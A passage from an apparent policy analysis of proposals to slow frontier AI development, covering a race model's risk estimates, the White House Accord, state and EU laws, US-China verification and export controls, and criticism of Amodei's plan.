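|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the best common rule. But if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average of these two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The shared hazard then matters slightly more than the contest.

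These percentages depend heavily on how Gan sets up the model. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that figure. Gan therefore attributes to competition whatever impatience and shared danger cannot explain. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and is not a measurement.

It is more useful to compare one company adopting a rule with all of them adopting it. If one laboratory adopts the best common rule alone, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That fall is 27% of the reduction the same rule achieves when it binds everybody. The best rule nearly stops capability research. If the delay is capped at 12 months, about what Amodei's waiting period might gain, the chance of catastrophe is still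 nearly one half.

Gan finds one alternative to a binding rule, which is for every laboratory to immediately publish everything it learns about making AI more capable. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

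### What the Accord and existing laws can delay

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each agreed to set up internal controls on its models, assign a team to make sure the controls work, use an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention how fast companies may develop AI.

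Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. It might still make development safer. If the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. With the same share under a common rule, the chance would be about 4%. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a fault serious enough to persuade a board to delay. But the Accord does not require companies to publish what auditors find, so the board would face little outside pressure.

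According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company that breaks its voluntary promises can endanger the public. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Gan notes that doing so may raise antitrust concerns.

Existing state laws have little power to delay a model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a model. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the California law alongside its own scaling policy, so a company can give the state one document and follow another. A court might act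 sooner than a regulator, since the law under which California sued OpenAI lets judges issue injunctions.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. This could delay a release in Europe, and a company that wanted to launch everywhere at once might then delay its launch elsewhere too. But the developer could still train the model in the United States and use it there for research.

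### Agreements with China

An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, and the American lead is far shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

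The United States and China have begun with a much smaller step. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote to his essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for a deliberate attack, but it does not commit either to slowing down.

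A joint slowdown would need checks that each side trusts. Large data centres are the easiest to check, because satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply. Governments can also track advanced chips, which only a few factories make. OpenAI suggested in its May 2023 statement that an international body could monitor computing power and energy use.

Training runs are harder to verify. From outside, a data centre that trains a model can look much like one that serves customers. Inspectors would need records from the chips, or permission to repeat samples of the training and compare the results. Even then, they could not detect a better training method that a researcher had not yet used at large scale. They would also struggle to tell whether a finished model was writing code for its successor or for a safety test.

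The rules that address the danger most directly are therefore the hardest to verify between states. A waiting period applies directly to AI research by AI, but a government could break it without building anything visible to satellites. Countries would have some chance of catching each other exceeding a limit on computing power, although such a limit wouldn't cover improvements in methods. A first agreement would probably have to start with chips and data centres.

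Until there is an agreement, Amodei wants export controls to protect the American lead, so that American companies can go more carefully. InfoCom lists his requests: block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, protect model weights and secret methods, and act against distillation. Mowshowitz names three bills that Amodei supports: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location, which could also help verify an agreement.

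The more a speed limit slows American companies, the sooner Chinese companies would catch up. Suppose the American lead is seven months and Chinese companies keep advancing at the pace both countries do now. If a law made each American generation take 31% longer, as in the half-speed column of the earlier table, China would gain nearly three months a year and catch up after about two and a half years. If each generation took 61% longer, China would catch up after about a year and a half. Chinese companies that depend on American models for part of their progress would take longer.

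Export controls could extend this time, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust American proposals for a slowdown. Amodei wants both controls and talks. The two are compatible if American negotiators would relax some controls in return for inspections, but much less so if the controls are permanent.

### Regulators, incumbents and the president

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Officials can be wrong about which models are dangerous, and may come to rely on the companies they regulate for staff and information. Amodei's plan offers some protection, because evaluators would give the public a second opinion and states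 could set stricter rules. Courts could still hold a company liable if its regulator had been too lenient. None of this protects a company from a regulator that blocks a safe model, so the law would also need deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

Le Pogam also argues that established companies would write the rules and keep others out, since only they can afford the lawyers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so a start-up could grow without these costs until it approached the frontier. It would then face the same obligations as companies with far more money. Official testers could offset only part of this disadvantage by charging small companies less.

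Developers might also move abroad. A country could bar companies from selling models in its market unless they had followed its rules during training, wherever they trained them. Companies would find it hard to give up American customers and chips, though a military project would not need the customers.

President Trump is the most immediate obstacle to a federal speed limit. InfoCom reports that he argues for lighter rules, citing the risk that China will catch up. According to Lotz, the balance of power in Washington is about to shift, and a new Congress meets in January 2027. But Trump could veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses.

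Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay. But in a social media post that Common Dreams quotes, he pointed out that the company had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says that getting as much as possible of his five principles into law will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong federal bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.
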